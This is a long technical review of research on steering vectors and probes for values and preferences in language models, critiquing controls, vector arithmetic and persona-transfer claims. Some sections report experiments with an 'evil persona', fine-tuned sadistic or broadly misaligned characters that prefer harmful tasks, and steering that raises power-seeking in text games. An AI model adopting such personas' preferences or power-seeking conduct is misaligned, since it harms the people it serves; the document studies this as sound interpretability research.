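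They then steered the model towards each value and measured how often it chose answers that reflected each of the other 19. With the four methods based on differences between activations, the effect tended to decline with distance around the circle. The rank correlation between closeness and average effect was 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. For the three methods trained on answers, it was 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and negative in Llama. Each correlation was calculated from only ten distances, so the smaller ones are weak evidence either way.

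Abootorabi and colleagues describe the pattern as raising compatible values and suppressing opposed ones, but their adjustment of the scores makes this hard to judge. They subtracted each steering vector's average effect and each measured value's average change. Suppose a benevolence vector makes answers reflecting compatible values 12 percentage points more common and those reflecting opposed values 4 points more common, with an average of 8. Subtracting the average leaves +4 and −4, so the opposed values appear to fall although they rose. The subtraction also removes any general increase in answers that mention values, a side effect that could look like a shared representation.

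Vocabulary could also explain part of the circle. Texts about caring for friends and texts about equality use similar words, and many of the study's source arguments were labelled with several values. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation between the mean difference and the circle fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama. The circle remained visible, but only about half of the arguments in this test had a single label.

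Schwartz's circle of human values may also be the wrong standard for some models. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, used questionnaire answers from Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B to infer, for each model, a network showing which of 17 values influenced which others. When a value changed, 57–74% of the values predicted to follow by the model's own network did so, compared with 43–51% for a network that GPT-4o drew up from Schwartz's theory. But 46–56% of the values predicted to stay the same by the models' own networks also changed.

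In that study, giving Gemma-2B a role with a name, job and personality type changed 14.6 of the 17 values on average, while amplifying one sparse autoencoder feature changed 4.3. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 7.7 and 4.2. These results don't contradict SteerScope, because its prompts asked for one concept rather than a whole character.

Researchers need a separate score for each value to see these patterns. Liscio and colleagues measured steering by the difference between two values' scores, which they acknowledge can't show whether one rose or the other fell. This matters because opposed values don't always move by equal amounts. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), steering towards two opposed values at once often lowered one sharply while the other barely changed, as when conformity dominated hedonism.

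Whether a spillover is an error therefore depends on the claim. A shift in loyalty is unwanted if a developer is trying to change honesty alone, but its absence would count against a researcher's claim to have found the weight on benevolence. The researcher should write down the expected pattern before steering, then check for it in both questionnaires and decisions. A match in both would make agreement or incoherence an unlikely explanation, but two separate mechanisms, each learned from human writing, could produce the same pattern.

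### What each control can rule out

No single control covers all of these possibilities.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Any push of this size moves both scores | Changes in style, agreement or topic |
| Vectors for unrelated values | A component common to many value vectors | Side effects peculiar to the honesty examples |
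| Capability and coherence tests | General damage to the model | Fluent changes in style or agreement |
| Measured length and agreement | Those two explanations | Other changes in style |

Random vectors are the easiest control to pass. Ong and colleagues found that a random vector changed the scores by only about 0.007 points at 7.5 times the usual strength, although they tested just six cases. A random vector has almost no component along any particular direction, so an honesty vector can easily have a larger effect without acting on honesty. For a more demanding control, Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels on their training examples before taking the mean difference. The resulting vector retains the ordinary variation in the training text but not the contrast between the two groups. The averages of two random groups are usually close together, so this vector needs to be scaled to the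 same length as the real one.

Vectors for unrelated values are more informative because they show whether an effect is specific to honesty. Mismatched probes would have served the same purpose in *BACH-V*'s steering tests, which didn't include them. Effects common to several values are a realistic concern. When *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trade-offs between pairs of values, directions built from fifteen other pairs also shifted the trade-offs. Giving vectors equal length doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, so researchers should also match their effects on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

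The same paper scored the coherence of answers from 0 to 100 and found that it fell as steering got stronger. Researchers should therefore look for the joint shift at strengths where the answers are still coherent. If the shift appears only when the answers become incoherent, random answering is a plausible explanation.

A questionnaire that covers many values can directly measure whether steering makes a model agree more in general. Han and colleagues, for example, tested value vectors on portraits with a six-point scale. Suppose steering raises the rating for honesty from 4 to 5 and the average over all portraits from 3.5 to 4.4. The average rose by 0.9, so only 0.1 of the increase for honesty is specific to that value. Decisions need a separate check for this tendency to agree, such as cases in which the honest choice is to say no. *The Value Axis* used a similar control for stated confidence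 by inverting the framing of the question.

### Adjusting for a change in length

Suppose a judge scores the model's self-descriptions and emails for honesty from 0 to 100, and steering makes both 60 words longer. The researcher uses unsteered texts to estimate how much the score rises with each extra word, then subtracts 60 times that amount from the steered texts' scores.

| | Self-description | Email |
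|---|---|---|
| Score before steering | 50 | 40 |
| Score after steering | 62 | 54 |
| Total change | 12 | 14 |
| Points per extra word in unsteered texts | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Change expected from 60 extra words | 9 | 12 |
| Change left over | 3 | 2 |

Correcting for length reduces the apparently strong joint effect on honesty by 75% for self-descriptions and 86% for emails. This correction is right if the judge scores text higher just for being longer.

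But the email may be longer because it is more honest. Blaming the courier takes one sentence, while admitting the mistake means explaining what happened, apologising and offering a refund. If so, the true effect of steering on the email is 14 points, and the adjustment has wrongly removed 12 of them. Both explanations fit the table equally well.

Comparing steered and unsteered emails of the same length can make steering appear to change honesty when it doesn't. Suppose half the complaints are simple and half are complicated. A simple complaint gets a 100-word email with an honesty score of 60, and a complicated one gets a 140-word email with a score of 40. Steering adds 40 words to every email but doesn't change its honesty. At 140 words, the steered emails all answer simple complaints and score 60, while the unsteered ones all answer complicated complaints and score 40, so steering appears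 to raise honesty by 20 points.

Ong and colleagues had a similar problem with steering strength. They tested whether a vector's size after passing through several layers predicted its total side effects, and found correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 in the three models. These fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56 when they controlled for steering strength. But they had steered more gently with vectors that disrupted the text more, so strength itself reflected how disruptive a vector was. They concluded that the control corrects too much, and treated the original correlations as upper bounds and the controlled ones as lower bounds.

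Their adjustment for length had a different outcome. They used unsteered answers to estimate how scores vary with length, as in the table, and subtracted that effect from the steered scores. The axis from elaboration to terseness still accounted for 71–76% of the variance, even though the vectors that lengthened answers most also pushed furthest along it (correlation 0.93–0.94). Steering had changed the content of the answers as well as their length, so correcting only for word count would miss much of this side effect.

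Changing length in an experiment is safer than adjusting for it afterwards. The researcher can steer with a vector for length until the texts are 60 words longer, then measure how far the honesty scores move. If they rise by 9 and 12 points, length and the elaboration that comes with it are enough to produce most of the joint shift. An editor could also cut the steered emails to their old length, keeping every admission and denial, and the judge could score them again. For decisions, the simplest solution is to have the model choose between two finished emails of equal length, so that steering cannot change the length of either.

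## Value directions extracted with and without a value instruction

Models trained to be honest seldom argue for lying, so a researcher who needs contrasting examples may tell the model which value to hold. A vector made from such examples may also make the model follow instructions more readily, and correcting for length would not catch this side effect. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han et al.) compares vectors made with and without a value instruction for each of Schwartz's ten values.

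### Making the two sets of vectors

The model under study answered 26,334 questions relevant to Schwartz's values, each taken from the opening of a real English conversation with a chatbot. It had no system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer expressed a given value, such as achievement. On 300 test items, it agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time. The *intrinsic vector* for achievement is the mean difference in activations between answers that expressed that value and answers that didn't.

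For the *prompted vector*, the researchers repeated the procedure with a system prompt, drawn at random from 500 versions, that assigned the value to the model. In some versions, they told the model that it valued stimulation, for example, and defined the term. In others, they asked it to role-play a person who rated the value 6 out of 6.

A prompted vector comes from comparing answers that expressed the assigned value with answers that didn't. All the answers come from runs with the instruction, so the instruction's presence cancels out. But the answers that expressed the value are also the ones that followed the instruction, so the vector is likely to mix the value with compliance, even if the model represents the two separately.

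Intrinsic vectors have a different weakness. They may reflect what the user asked about as well as the value expressed in the answer, because the answers that express a value and those that don't respond to different questions. For example, one answer that expressed achievement was to a user who wanted a higher salary, while one that did not was to a user who wanted to stop measuring their self-worth by their productivity. Both vectors for a value also draw on the same pool of questions, so topic alone could make them similar.

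### Tests on questionnaires, dilemmas and games

The main test used two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in five languages. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering with an intrinsic vector raised the score for the intended value by an average of 1.74 points on a six-point scale, compared with 2.21 for a prompted vector. Prompted vectors also had larger effects in four other models, with the difference ranging from 0.08 points in Qwen3-14B to 0.91 in Gemma-2-9B.

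These are best-case figures, because Han and colleagues tuned the steering on the same questionnaire. They chose the layer that moved each value's score most and the highest strength that lowered the MMLU score by less than five points. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the best layer for self-direction was 3 for the intrinsic vector and 27 for the prompted one. This large gap may reflect noise in the selection rather than two different locations. Steering this small model raised scores in English but mostly lowered them in Chinese, Spanish and Korean.

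The other tests were not used for tuning. In one of them, Value Portrait, the model rates how similar 284 replies from real conversations are to its own thoughts, so this test also measures stated values. Another uses 2,973 dilemmas written by GPT-4o, including one in which a team leader called Emily must decide whether to ask a colleague with problems at home to work overtime. The unsteered model suggested a private conversation and flexible hours. When steered with the intrinsic benevolence vector, it answered outright that she should not ask him.

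On the dilemmas, both kinds of vector made answers express the intended value more strongly, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, and prompted vectors again had a slightly larger effect. But in these dilemmas, as in the VALACT-15K scenarios, the model gives advice about someone else's problem.

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games, comes closer to measuring enacted values, because the model has to choose what its character does. The table shows how steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed two of the benchmark's scores, relative to the unsteered model.

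| Vector | Power-seeking | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic power | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Prompted power | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Intrinsic benevolence | −3.2% | −9.8% |
| Prompted benevolence | −3.1% | −7.5% |

A general push towards compliance or agreement can't by itself explain these results, since the power and benevolence vectors moved the scores in opposite directions. The experiment covered only two values, though, and used the whole vectors, so the compliance part of a prompted vector may still have contributed.

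### Removing the overlap

Han and colleagues subtracted from each vector the part that lay along the other, to find out what each contributes on its own. On the questionnaire, the intrinsic vector's effect fell from 1.74 to 0.47, but the prompted vector's fell only from 2.21 to 1.62. They infer that prompted vectors carry additional information, which probably accounts for their greater effect.

Some of this asymmetry follows from the subtraction itself. Suppose the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of c, and that the questionnaire score responds linearly to steering. Removing the overlap from the intrinsic vector then subtracts c times the prompted vector's effect, and vice versa. The weaker vector loses more because the stronger vector's effect is subtracted from its own. If we assume c = 0.5, the expected effects are close to several of the measured ones.

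| Vector | Questionnaire, measured | Questionnaire, expected | Free-form answers, measured | Free-form answers, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | | 0.98 | |
| Prompted | 2.21 | | 1.04 | |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.62 | 1.34 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

In the free-form version of the test, the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. The two remainders had almost the same effect in this version, as expected from the arithmetic.

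The questionnaire gap is too large for this explanation alone. Under these assumptions, the gap between the remainders is (1 + c) times the gap between the full vectors, so it can be at most twice as large. The gap between the full vectors is 0.47, which limits the gap between the remainders to 0.94, but the measured gap is 1.15. Prompted vectors may contain something else that affects ratings on a fixed scale, such as a tendency to agree with the portraits. Unequal vector lengths could also be responsible, because the steering formula doesn't scale the vectors to a common length.

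### A component common to all ten values

Subtracting each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted one gives stronger evidence for a compliance component. The ten resulting *difference vectors* were similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476, and their mean direction accounted for 48–68% of their variance.

The second figure adds little to the first, because if ten vectors of length one have an average pairwise cosine of 0.476, at least (1 + 9 × 0.476)/10, or 53%, of their total squared length must lie along their mean direction. The similarity itself is informative, though, because the vocabularies of security and hedonism have little in common, so whatever the ten differences share is unlikely to be specific to one value.

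Han and colleagues interpret the common direction as a mechanism for following instructions. Steering along it also made models more compliant outside the value tests.

Steering along this direction did not improve instruction following in general. On checkable instructions, such as including a keyword or keeping to a format, strong steering cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 30% to 15%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 28.5% to 30.4%. The researchers conclude that the direction works only within a model's existing abilities. That explains the lack of general improvement, but not why Llama lost half its accuracy. The results are also consistent with the direction representing a readiness to play the assigned character or to talk openly about values.

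The common component can also make unrelated vectors look alike. Han and colleagues compared their vectors with an altruism vector that other researchers had made from persona prompts. Its cosine similarity was 0.03 with the intrinsic power vector and 0.23 with the prompted power vector. Power has little to do with altruism, so the increase probably comes from prompting. A questionnaire vector and a decision vector could be similar for the same reason if the researcher used value instructions to make both.

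Prompted vectors differ from intrinsic ones in more than compliance, however. The researchers used the logit lens to see which words each vector makes more likely. After the overlap between the two achievement vectors was removed, the prompted vector still promoted "achievement", "excellence" and "goals", so it still contained something about the value, while the rest of the intrinsic vector promoted "features", "information" and "popular".

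The narrow vocabulary comes partly from the wording of the prompts. When the instructions described a value without naming it, the share of distinct three-word sequences in steered answers rose from 0.53 to 0.63, close to the 0.64 for intrinsic vectors. The intrinsic vectors still produced more varied answers by other measures.

### Why a shared axis always appears

Han and colleagues also used singular value decomposition (SVD) to look for what the two vectors have in common. SVD finds the axis with the most *energy*, which is the sum of the vectors' squared projections onto that axis. They called this the shared axis and the one at right angles to it the difference axis.

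SVD returns a first axis for any two vectors, even unrelated ones. For two unit vectors with cosine similarity c ≥ 0, the axis halfway between them is a first axis. Each vector's projection onto it is √((1 + c)/2), the cosine of half the angle between the two vectors. The squared projections sum to 1 + c out of a total of 2, so the first axis accounts for (1 + c)/2 of the energy.

| Cosine between the vectors | Energy on the first axis | Energy on the second axis | Cosine of each vector with the halfway axis |
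|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 35% | 0.81 |

When c = 0, the vectors are perpendicular, but each still has a similarity of 0.71 to the halfway axis. (SVD has no unique answer here, because every axis in their plane carries half the energy.) In the network with separate numbers for statements and decisions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the halfway axis (0.71, 0.71). Steering one unit along it raises both the statement and the decision by 0.71, even though the network has no shared variable.

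At c = 0.3, the first axis carries almost two thirds of the energy. That fraction follows from the cosine of 0.3, so it is not additional evidence of substantial sharing.

The method can mislead even more if the vectors differ in length, and the researchers did not scale them before applying SVD. If two perpendicular vectors have lengths 2 and 1, the first axis points exactly along the longer one and carries 80% of the energy, so the "shared" axis contains nothing of the shorter vector.

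The cosine is therefore the better evidence of overlap. The intrinsic and prompted vectors for the same value had positive cosines at every layer. If those cosines are well above zero, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but a shared topic could still explain them. If an intrinsic benevolence vector is much closer to the prompted benevolence vector than to the prompted power vector, the overlap is at least specific to benevolence or the topics that usually accompany it.

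### Neurons and the circle of values

Two further results could support the claim that the shared axis has a function. The first comes from individual neurons, each of which adds to the residual stream in a fixed direction. Han and colleagues called a neuron shared if it wrote mainly along the shared axis, and unique if it wrote mainly towards either end of the difference axis. They amplified each group and measured the change in questionnaire scores, averaged over the five languages.

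| Model | Shared neurons | Unique to intrinsic | Unique to prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.44 | +0.39 | +0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.72 | +0.47 | +0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.37 |

Shared neurons had the largest effect in the first and second models, though only by a small margin in the second. In the smallest model, amplifying any of the groups lowered the scores.

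Even the result for the first model could occur without a common mechanism. Amplifying neurons that write along an axis also steers the model along it, and an axis halfway between two effective vectors will usually be effective too. Suppose the intrinsic and prompted vectors were perpendicular, equally long and linear in their effects. A vector of the same length along the halfway axis would raise the score by (1.74 + 2.21)/√2, or 2.79 points, while one along the difference axis would change it by only 0.33. There were also more shared neurons at every threshold tried, so amplifying all of them would steer the model more strongly.

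When GPT-4o-mini described what activated each neuron, only 5.0–8.7% of the descriptions had an identifiable connection to values, depending on how strictly the researchers selected neurons. Some shared neurons responded to religion or collective welfare, but one of the top shared neurons for hedonism in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded to groups of people acting together.

The shared axes for the ten values also partly reproduce Schwartz's circle. The researchers projected the axes onto a plane, rotated and resized the projection to fit the circle, and measured the fit with R², where 1 is perfect.

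| Model | Four groups of values: shared axes | Four groups: random directions | Ten values: shared axes | Ten values: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Four points are easy to fit to a circle, so even random directions score above 0.5. With all ten values, the shared axes scored clearly higher than random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the other two models, the 95% intervals overlap. The axes scored higher than shuffled value labels in all three models, so they ordered the values better than chance.

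The difference axes showed no such circle, which suggests that information about how values relate lies mostly along the shared axes. But each shared axis is roughly an average of two vectors, so the circle could come from just one of them. It would be more informative to recover the circle separately from the intrinsic and the prompted vectors, then check whether one rotation fits both. Even if one does, vocabulary could explain the match, as in the tests of value spillover.

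### Before treating a prompted vector as the model's own value

In a plain-language summary, Han and colleagues say that training and prompting are "not simple substitutes" for giving a model values. An honesty vector extracted with an honesty instruction may therefore be useful for control while showing little about how much weight the model gives honesty when nobody has mentioned it. Prompts can also change how a model ranks its values. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (2026) tried six kinds of prompt on eight models, including direct instructions, personas and scenarios, and found that the value rankings of larger models shifted much more easily than those of smaller models.

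A researcher should first make a comparison vector without any value instruction, keeping the question constant. For the shop's model, this means sampling many replies to the same complaint and taking the mean difference between the honest and dishonest ones. The complaint's topic then can't explain the difference between the two groups.

The next step is to test whether a vector changes honesty or compliance by steering under opposite instructions. Suppose one system prompt tells the model to value honesty and another tells it to treat honesty as unimportant. A vector that gives honesty more weight should shift the model towards the honest email under both prompts, while a vector that increases compliance should shift it towards that email under the first prompt and away from it under the second.

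If the two effects simply add up, their sizes are easy to calculate. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of the honest email by 3 under the first prompt and lowers them by 1 under the second. The effect that doesn't depend on the instruction is the average of +3 and −1, which is 1. The effect of compliance is half the difference between them, which is 2. Compliance would then account for two-thirds of the increase under the first prompt.

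The instruction-independent part of the vector could still represent general agreement or a change in style, so it needs the controls for those too. Steering with it, at a layer and strength chosen on other tasks, should change the model's choices when there is no value instruction. Replacing the activation's component along this part's direction with values from other uninstructed runs can show whether the model's choices ordinarily depend on it.

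## Preference and trait directions under different personas

A persona prompt changes more than a value instruction does, because it gives the model a whole character with its own likes and dislikes. A direction that predicted and controlled choices whichever character the model was playing would be a better candidate for a general value variable than one that worked only for the default assistant.

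In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Oscar Gilg and three colleagues looked for such a direction in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They measured preferences by having each model choose which of two tasks to do.

### A preference vector from choices between tasks

The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and ranged from everyday requests and competition maths to requests for help with crimes. In each trial the model saw two tasks, picked one and completed it. The researchers then gave every task a utility μ that made the observed choices as likely as possible. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, gives the formula:

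P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If tasks A and B have equal utility, the model picks each half the time, and if A's utility is higher by 1, the model picks A 84% of the time.

To build the probe, the researchers gave the model one task at a time, without asking it to choose, and recorded its activation at the token that ends the user's turn. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict each task's utility from the activation. On new tasks, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the test tasks came from a topic absent from the training data, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

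### What a text encoder can rule out

A probe could do this well by recognising tasks, without any representation of how much the model likes them. If Gemma prefers maths problems to phishing scams, a direction for "this is maths" will predict its choices between them. To measure how well a task's content alone predicts Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a *text encoder*, a separate network that summarises a text as a vector. The encoder has no access to Gemma's activations, so anything this second probe predicts must be predictable from the text.

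The advantage of activations over a text encoder in predicting preferences depends on the encoder. The earlier report used one with 22 million parameters, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's activations. A commenter objected that this was not a fair baseline. An encoder with 8 billion parameters predicted preferences almost as well as activations from Gemma before instruction tuning, which reached a correlation of 0.63. The later paper uses the larger encoder, and both models' activations still predict preferences better than it does, by a wider margin on unseen topics.

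This leaves open the possibility that Gemma's activations contain more detail about tasks than the encoder's representations do, including how hard a maths problem is. The commenter suggested checking this by using each of two models' activations to predict both models' preferences. If one model's activations contained more task detail, they would better predict both sets of preferences. If each model's activations were best at predicting its own preferences, greater detail could not be the reason.

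Gilg and colleagues instead kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. Prompts such as "you adore cheese" and "you hate cheese" changed both the probe's scores and the model's choices. For tasks about the subject named in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. In a finer test, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in one sentence about an interest. The task matching that interest ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

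The experiment rules out features that depend only on the task, but it doesn't rule out features that depend on both the task and the prompt. The paper argues that a descriptive probe would miss an edit to one sentence of the prompt, but that edit would also change a descriptive feature such as "the prompt contains praise for this subject".

The evil persona was a harder case. Its prompt tells the model that it is Damien Kross, who enjoys suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics, supplied a response fulfilling each request, and read the probe at the end of each response. The table shows the average score for harmful requests minus the average for benign ones.

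| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the probe on Gemma's activations changed sign, which Gilg and colleagues take as direct evidence of valuation. But the encoder's gap also shrank by about two-thirds, and its scores for true and false statements did change sign when a prompt told the model to lie. The encoder probe was trained on the same utilities, so it too can pick up from the text what a character would favour, and it is not a purely descriptive baseline.

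The gap also changed sign in only one place. In Qwen, and in Gemma at the end of the user's request, the evil persona shrank the gap without reversing it.

### Steering one task against the other

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23 of Gemma, steering with a vector up to 6% as long as the average activation changed the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The change was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign, and about half as large when they steered only one task.

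A change of persona is unlikely to explain this swing. A new persona would judge both tasks by the same preferences, but the model favoured whichever task had the vector added to its tokens.

The earlier report, which used a vector from layer 31, found a shift of only about 17%, even though the model was undecided on the pairs tested. Later tests showed that steering works between layers 17 and 26 and fails above layer 35, although the probe predicts preferences best at layer 32. The figures of 0.01 and 0.99 slightly overstate the effect because the researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, but an effect this large doesn't depend on that choice.

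The vector is therefore sufficient to change Gemma's choices, but it is much less clear whether Gemma ordinarily uses it. Removing the direction from every token left 98–99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23. Other directions carry much of the same information. A new probe trained after the removal predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as before, though it no longer worked on unseen topics. Replacing the activation at the end-of-turn token changed many choices, but that activation contains far more than one direction.

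The control for the removal experiment is puzzling because removing a random direction disrupted choices more than removing the preference vector did, leaving only 75–96% of them the same. A random direction in a 5,376-dimensional space normally contains about 1/5,376 of an activation's squared length, so removing it should have little effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the random directions overlapped with directions the model was using, but the experiment is hard to interpret without an explanation of why the preference vector overlapped less with those directions.

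### Does the vector belong to the assistant?

The next test used six personas besides the default assistant: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and the evil persona. Gilg and colleagues chose these personas from a larger set so that their preferences would differ, and fitted separate utilities for each.

The researchers applied the Assistant's probe to activations recorded while the model played each of six other personas. They reasoned that if the probe tracked only the Assistant's preferences, it could predict another persona's utilities no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. The probe did better for all six personas. For the evil persona, the Assistant's utilities correlated with the persona's at −0.146, while the probe's predictions correlated with the persona's at +0.243. Probes trained on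 the other personas also beat this baseline, in all 42 pairings.

A probe can beat the baseline without a shared valuation. Suppose tasks differ in how clear they are, q, and how kind they are, k, and that the two vary independently with equal variance. If the Assistant's utility is q + k and the evil persona's is q − 2k, the utilities correlate at −0.32. Suppose also that the evil prompt removes k from the activations at the token the probe reads. The Assistant's probe then tracks only q, which correlates with the evil persona's utilities at +0.45, even though the probe has picked up nothing of that persona's taste for cruelty.

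Something like this may have happened in Gemma. The transfer test uses activations from the end of the user's request, where the evil persona shrank the gap between harmful and benign tasks but did not reverse it. Reporting the correlation separately for tasks on which the two personas disagree would show whether it did.

The probes are also biased towards the persona they were trained on. When a probe trained on one of the six personas was applied to activations from another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 on average with the utilities of the training persona and at only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, training on four personas instead of one raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71.

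The steering results are better evidence that the personas share something. The Assistant's vector changed choices under all six personas, with an average swing of 0.90 and none below 0.81. The personas share at least a late step that turns a signal marking a task into a choice of that task.

Other experiments changed the persona by fine-tuning, and their results conflict. The table compares them with the prompted evil persona.

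| Probe trained on | Applied to | Correlation between the two sets of utilities | Correlation of predictions with the new utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's assistant | Prompted evil persona | −0.146 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.1-8B's assistant | Fine-tuned misaligned character | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen's assistant | Fine-tuned sadist | not reported | −0.10 |
| Fine-tuned sadist | Qwen's assistant | not reported | 0.05 |

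The near-zero transfer to the sadist is the clearest result against sharing. Both probes worked well in their own settings, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71, and the fine-tuned model did prefer cruelty, picking the harmful task 78% of the time. But the comparison is weaker without the correlation between the two personas' utilities. The sadist's preferences are roughly the reverse of the assistant's, so if that correlation were −0.5, for example, a transfer of −0.10 would exceed the baseline, just as +0.243 did for the evil persona.

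Fine-tuning may change a model more deeply than a prompt does. *When role playing do models believe what they say* reports that models fine-tuned into broad misalignment stood by their bad claims about half the time when challenged, and that the training broadly shifted their representation of truth. But the misaligned Llama character was also fine-tuned, and the assistant's probe still partly predicted its preferences. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a small model may fit the preferences of all its personas into the same few directions, while a large one can keep them separate.

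Even for prompted personas, the evidence is less settled than it appears from the later paper's figures. The assistant's probe predicted the utilities of a Damien Kross persona at −0.16 in the earlier report and at +0.243 in the later paper. The earlier experiment read a neighbouring token and used fewer tasks, and nobody has shown which of these differences changed the result.

Steering did not work well in Qwen either. The swing at the best of six layers was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and pushes of up to twice the average activation length raised it to at most 0.17. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. The weak effect may be partly because Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Steering is known to have weaker effects on such models. The probe's weights may also have been a poor choice of steering vector, as they often were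 in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. Steering along the mean difference between liked and disliked tasks would test this.

The paper's abstract describes the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". The more cautious wording in the conclusion, "some preference information transfers", fits the results better.

### Why nearly perpendicular probes can read the same thing

The seven personas' probes point in very different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. These low similarities don't prove that each persona has its own preference feature.

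Suppose the model stores one preference, z, in two numbers of its activation. When it plays the mathematician, the first number is exactly z and the second is z plus noise. When it plays the slacker, the two are swapped. The best probe for the mathematician has weights (1, 0), and the best probe for the slacker has weights (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, although both probes measure z. If the noise has the same variance as z, the mathematician's probe still has a correlation of 0.71 with z when the model plays the slacker.

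Gilg and colleagues give a different reason, that a network with more parameters than it needs can encode the same direction through many weight configurations. But the weights of a linear probe already are a direction in activation space. What matters is that the numbers in an activation are correlated, so that different weights can produce similar readings. The correlation between the readings of two probes, w₁ and w₂, on the same activations is

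w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations. This equals the cosine similarity only when Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. The formula is a better guide than the cosine to whether two probes read similar things, though two probes can also give correlated readings just because both separate the same two groups of items, as happened with the valence-assent axis.

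Estimation error also lowers the cosine similarity between probes. Suppose two probes for the same persona, trained on separate sets of tasks, have a similarity of only 0.3. A measured similarity of 0.09 between personas would then be about 0.09/0.3 = 0.3 without the error, provided all the probes had equally many training tasks. Gilg and colleagues retrained the Assistant's probe five times, leaving out one task collection each time, and got similarities between 0.71 and 0.96 with the original. Each retrained probe shared about three-quarters or more of its training tasks with the original, so much of the error was common to both.

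The post *I and thou turning the mirror on the machine* compares vectors for a trait in the model with vectors for the same trait in the user, and finds them nearly perpendicular. Vectors from separate halves of the data agreed well, so noise is unlikely to be the cause. A reliable difference in direction can still come from one underlying variable, as in the example with two copies of z.

Perpendicular directions can still have overlapping effects. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) steered Llama-3-8B and Mistral-8B along directions for the Big Five personality traits. Steering one trait changed others, even after the researchers made the directions exactly perpendicular. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* similarly found that removing the overlap between trait vectors made a negligible difference to behaviour.

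### Preference or compliance?

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma on open-ended prompts, applying the vector to the whole text. Under the evil persona, steering at a strength of 3% raised the answers' evilness ratings from 3.14 to 4.9. The ratings stayed at 1.02, near the bottom of the scale, at every strength under the default assistant.

A vector that made the model follow its persona prompt more closely would have this effect, and Han and colleagues found such a compliance component in vectors made with value instructions. The paper's appendix gives six replies to this objection.

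The best evidence that the vector does not just increase compliance with the persona prompt comes from choices between tasks. When steered towards a benign task and away from a harmful one, the evil persona chose the benign one. Greater compliance should have led it to choose the harmful task wherever the vector was added.

Another reply is that steering kept most of its effect when the evil prompt was moved to an earlier turn, with the probability of choosing the steered task still ranging from 0.10 to 0.90. This shows little, because the prompt was still in the context and the model could have been complying with it. A further reply is that the probe transferred to fine-tuned Llama characters. This is more relevant because those models had no persona prompt, but it covers only the probe's predictions, not the effects of steering.

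A fourth reply relies on conflicting instructions. A prompt that describes the model as loving maths and hating cheese doesn't determine how much the model should want a maths problem about cheese. The probe's scores still correlated with the model's choices, at 0.86 and 0.88 in two versions of the test. But a probe that registered how strongly the model was following each half of the prompt could produce the same result.

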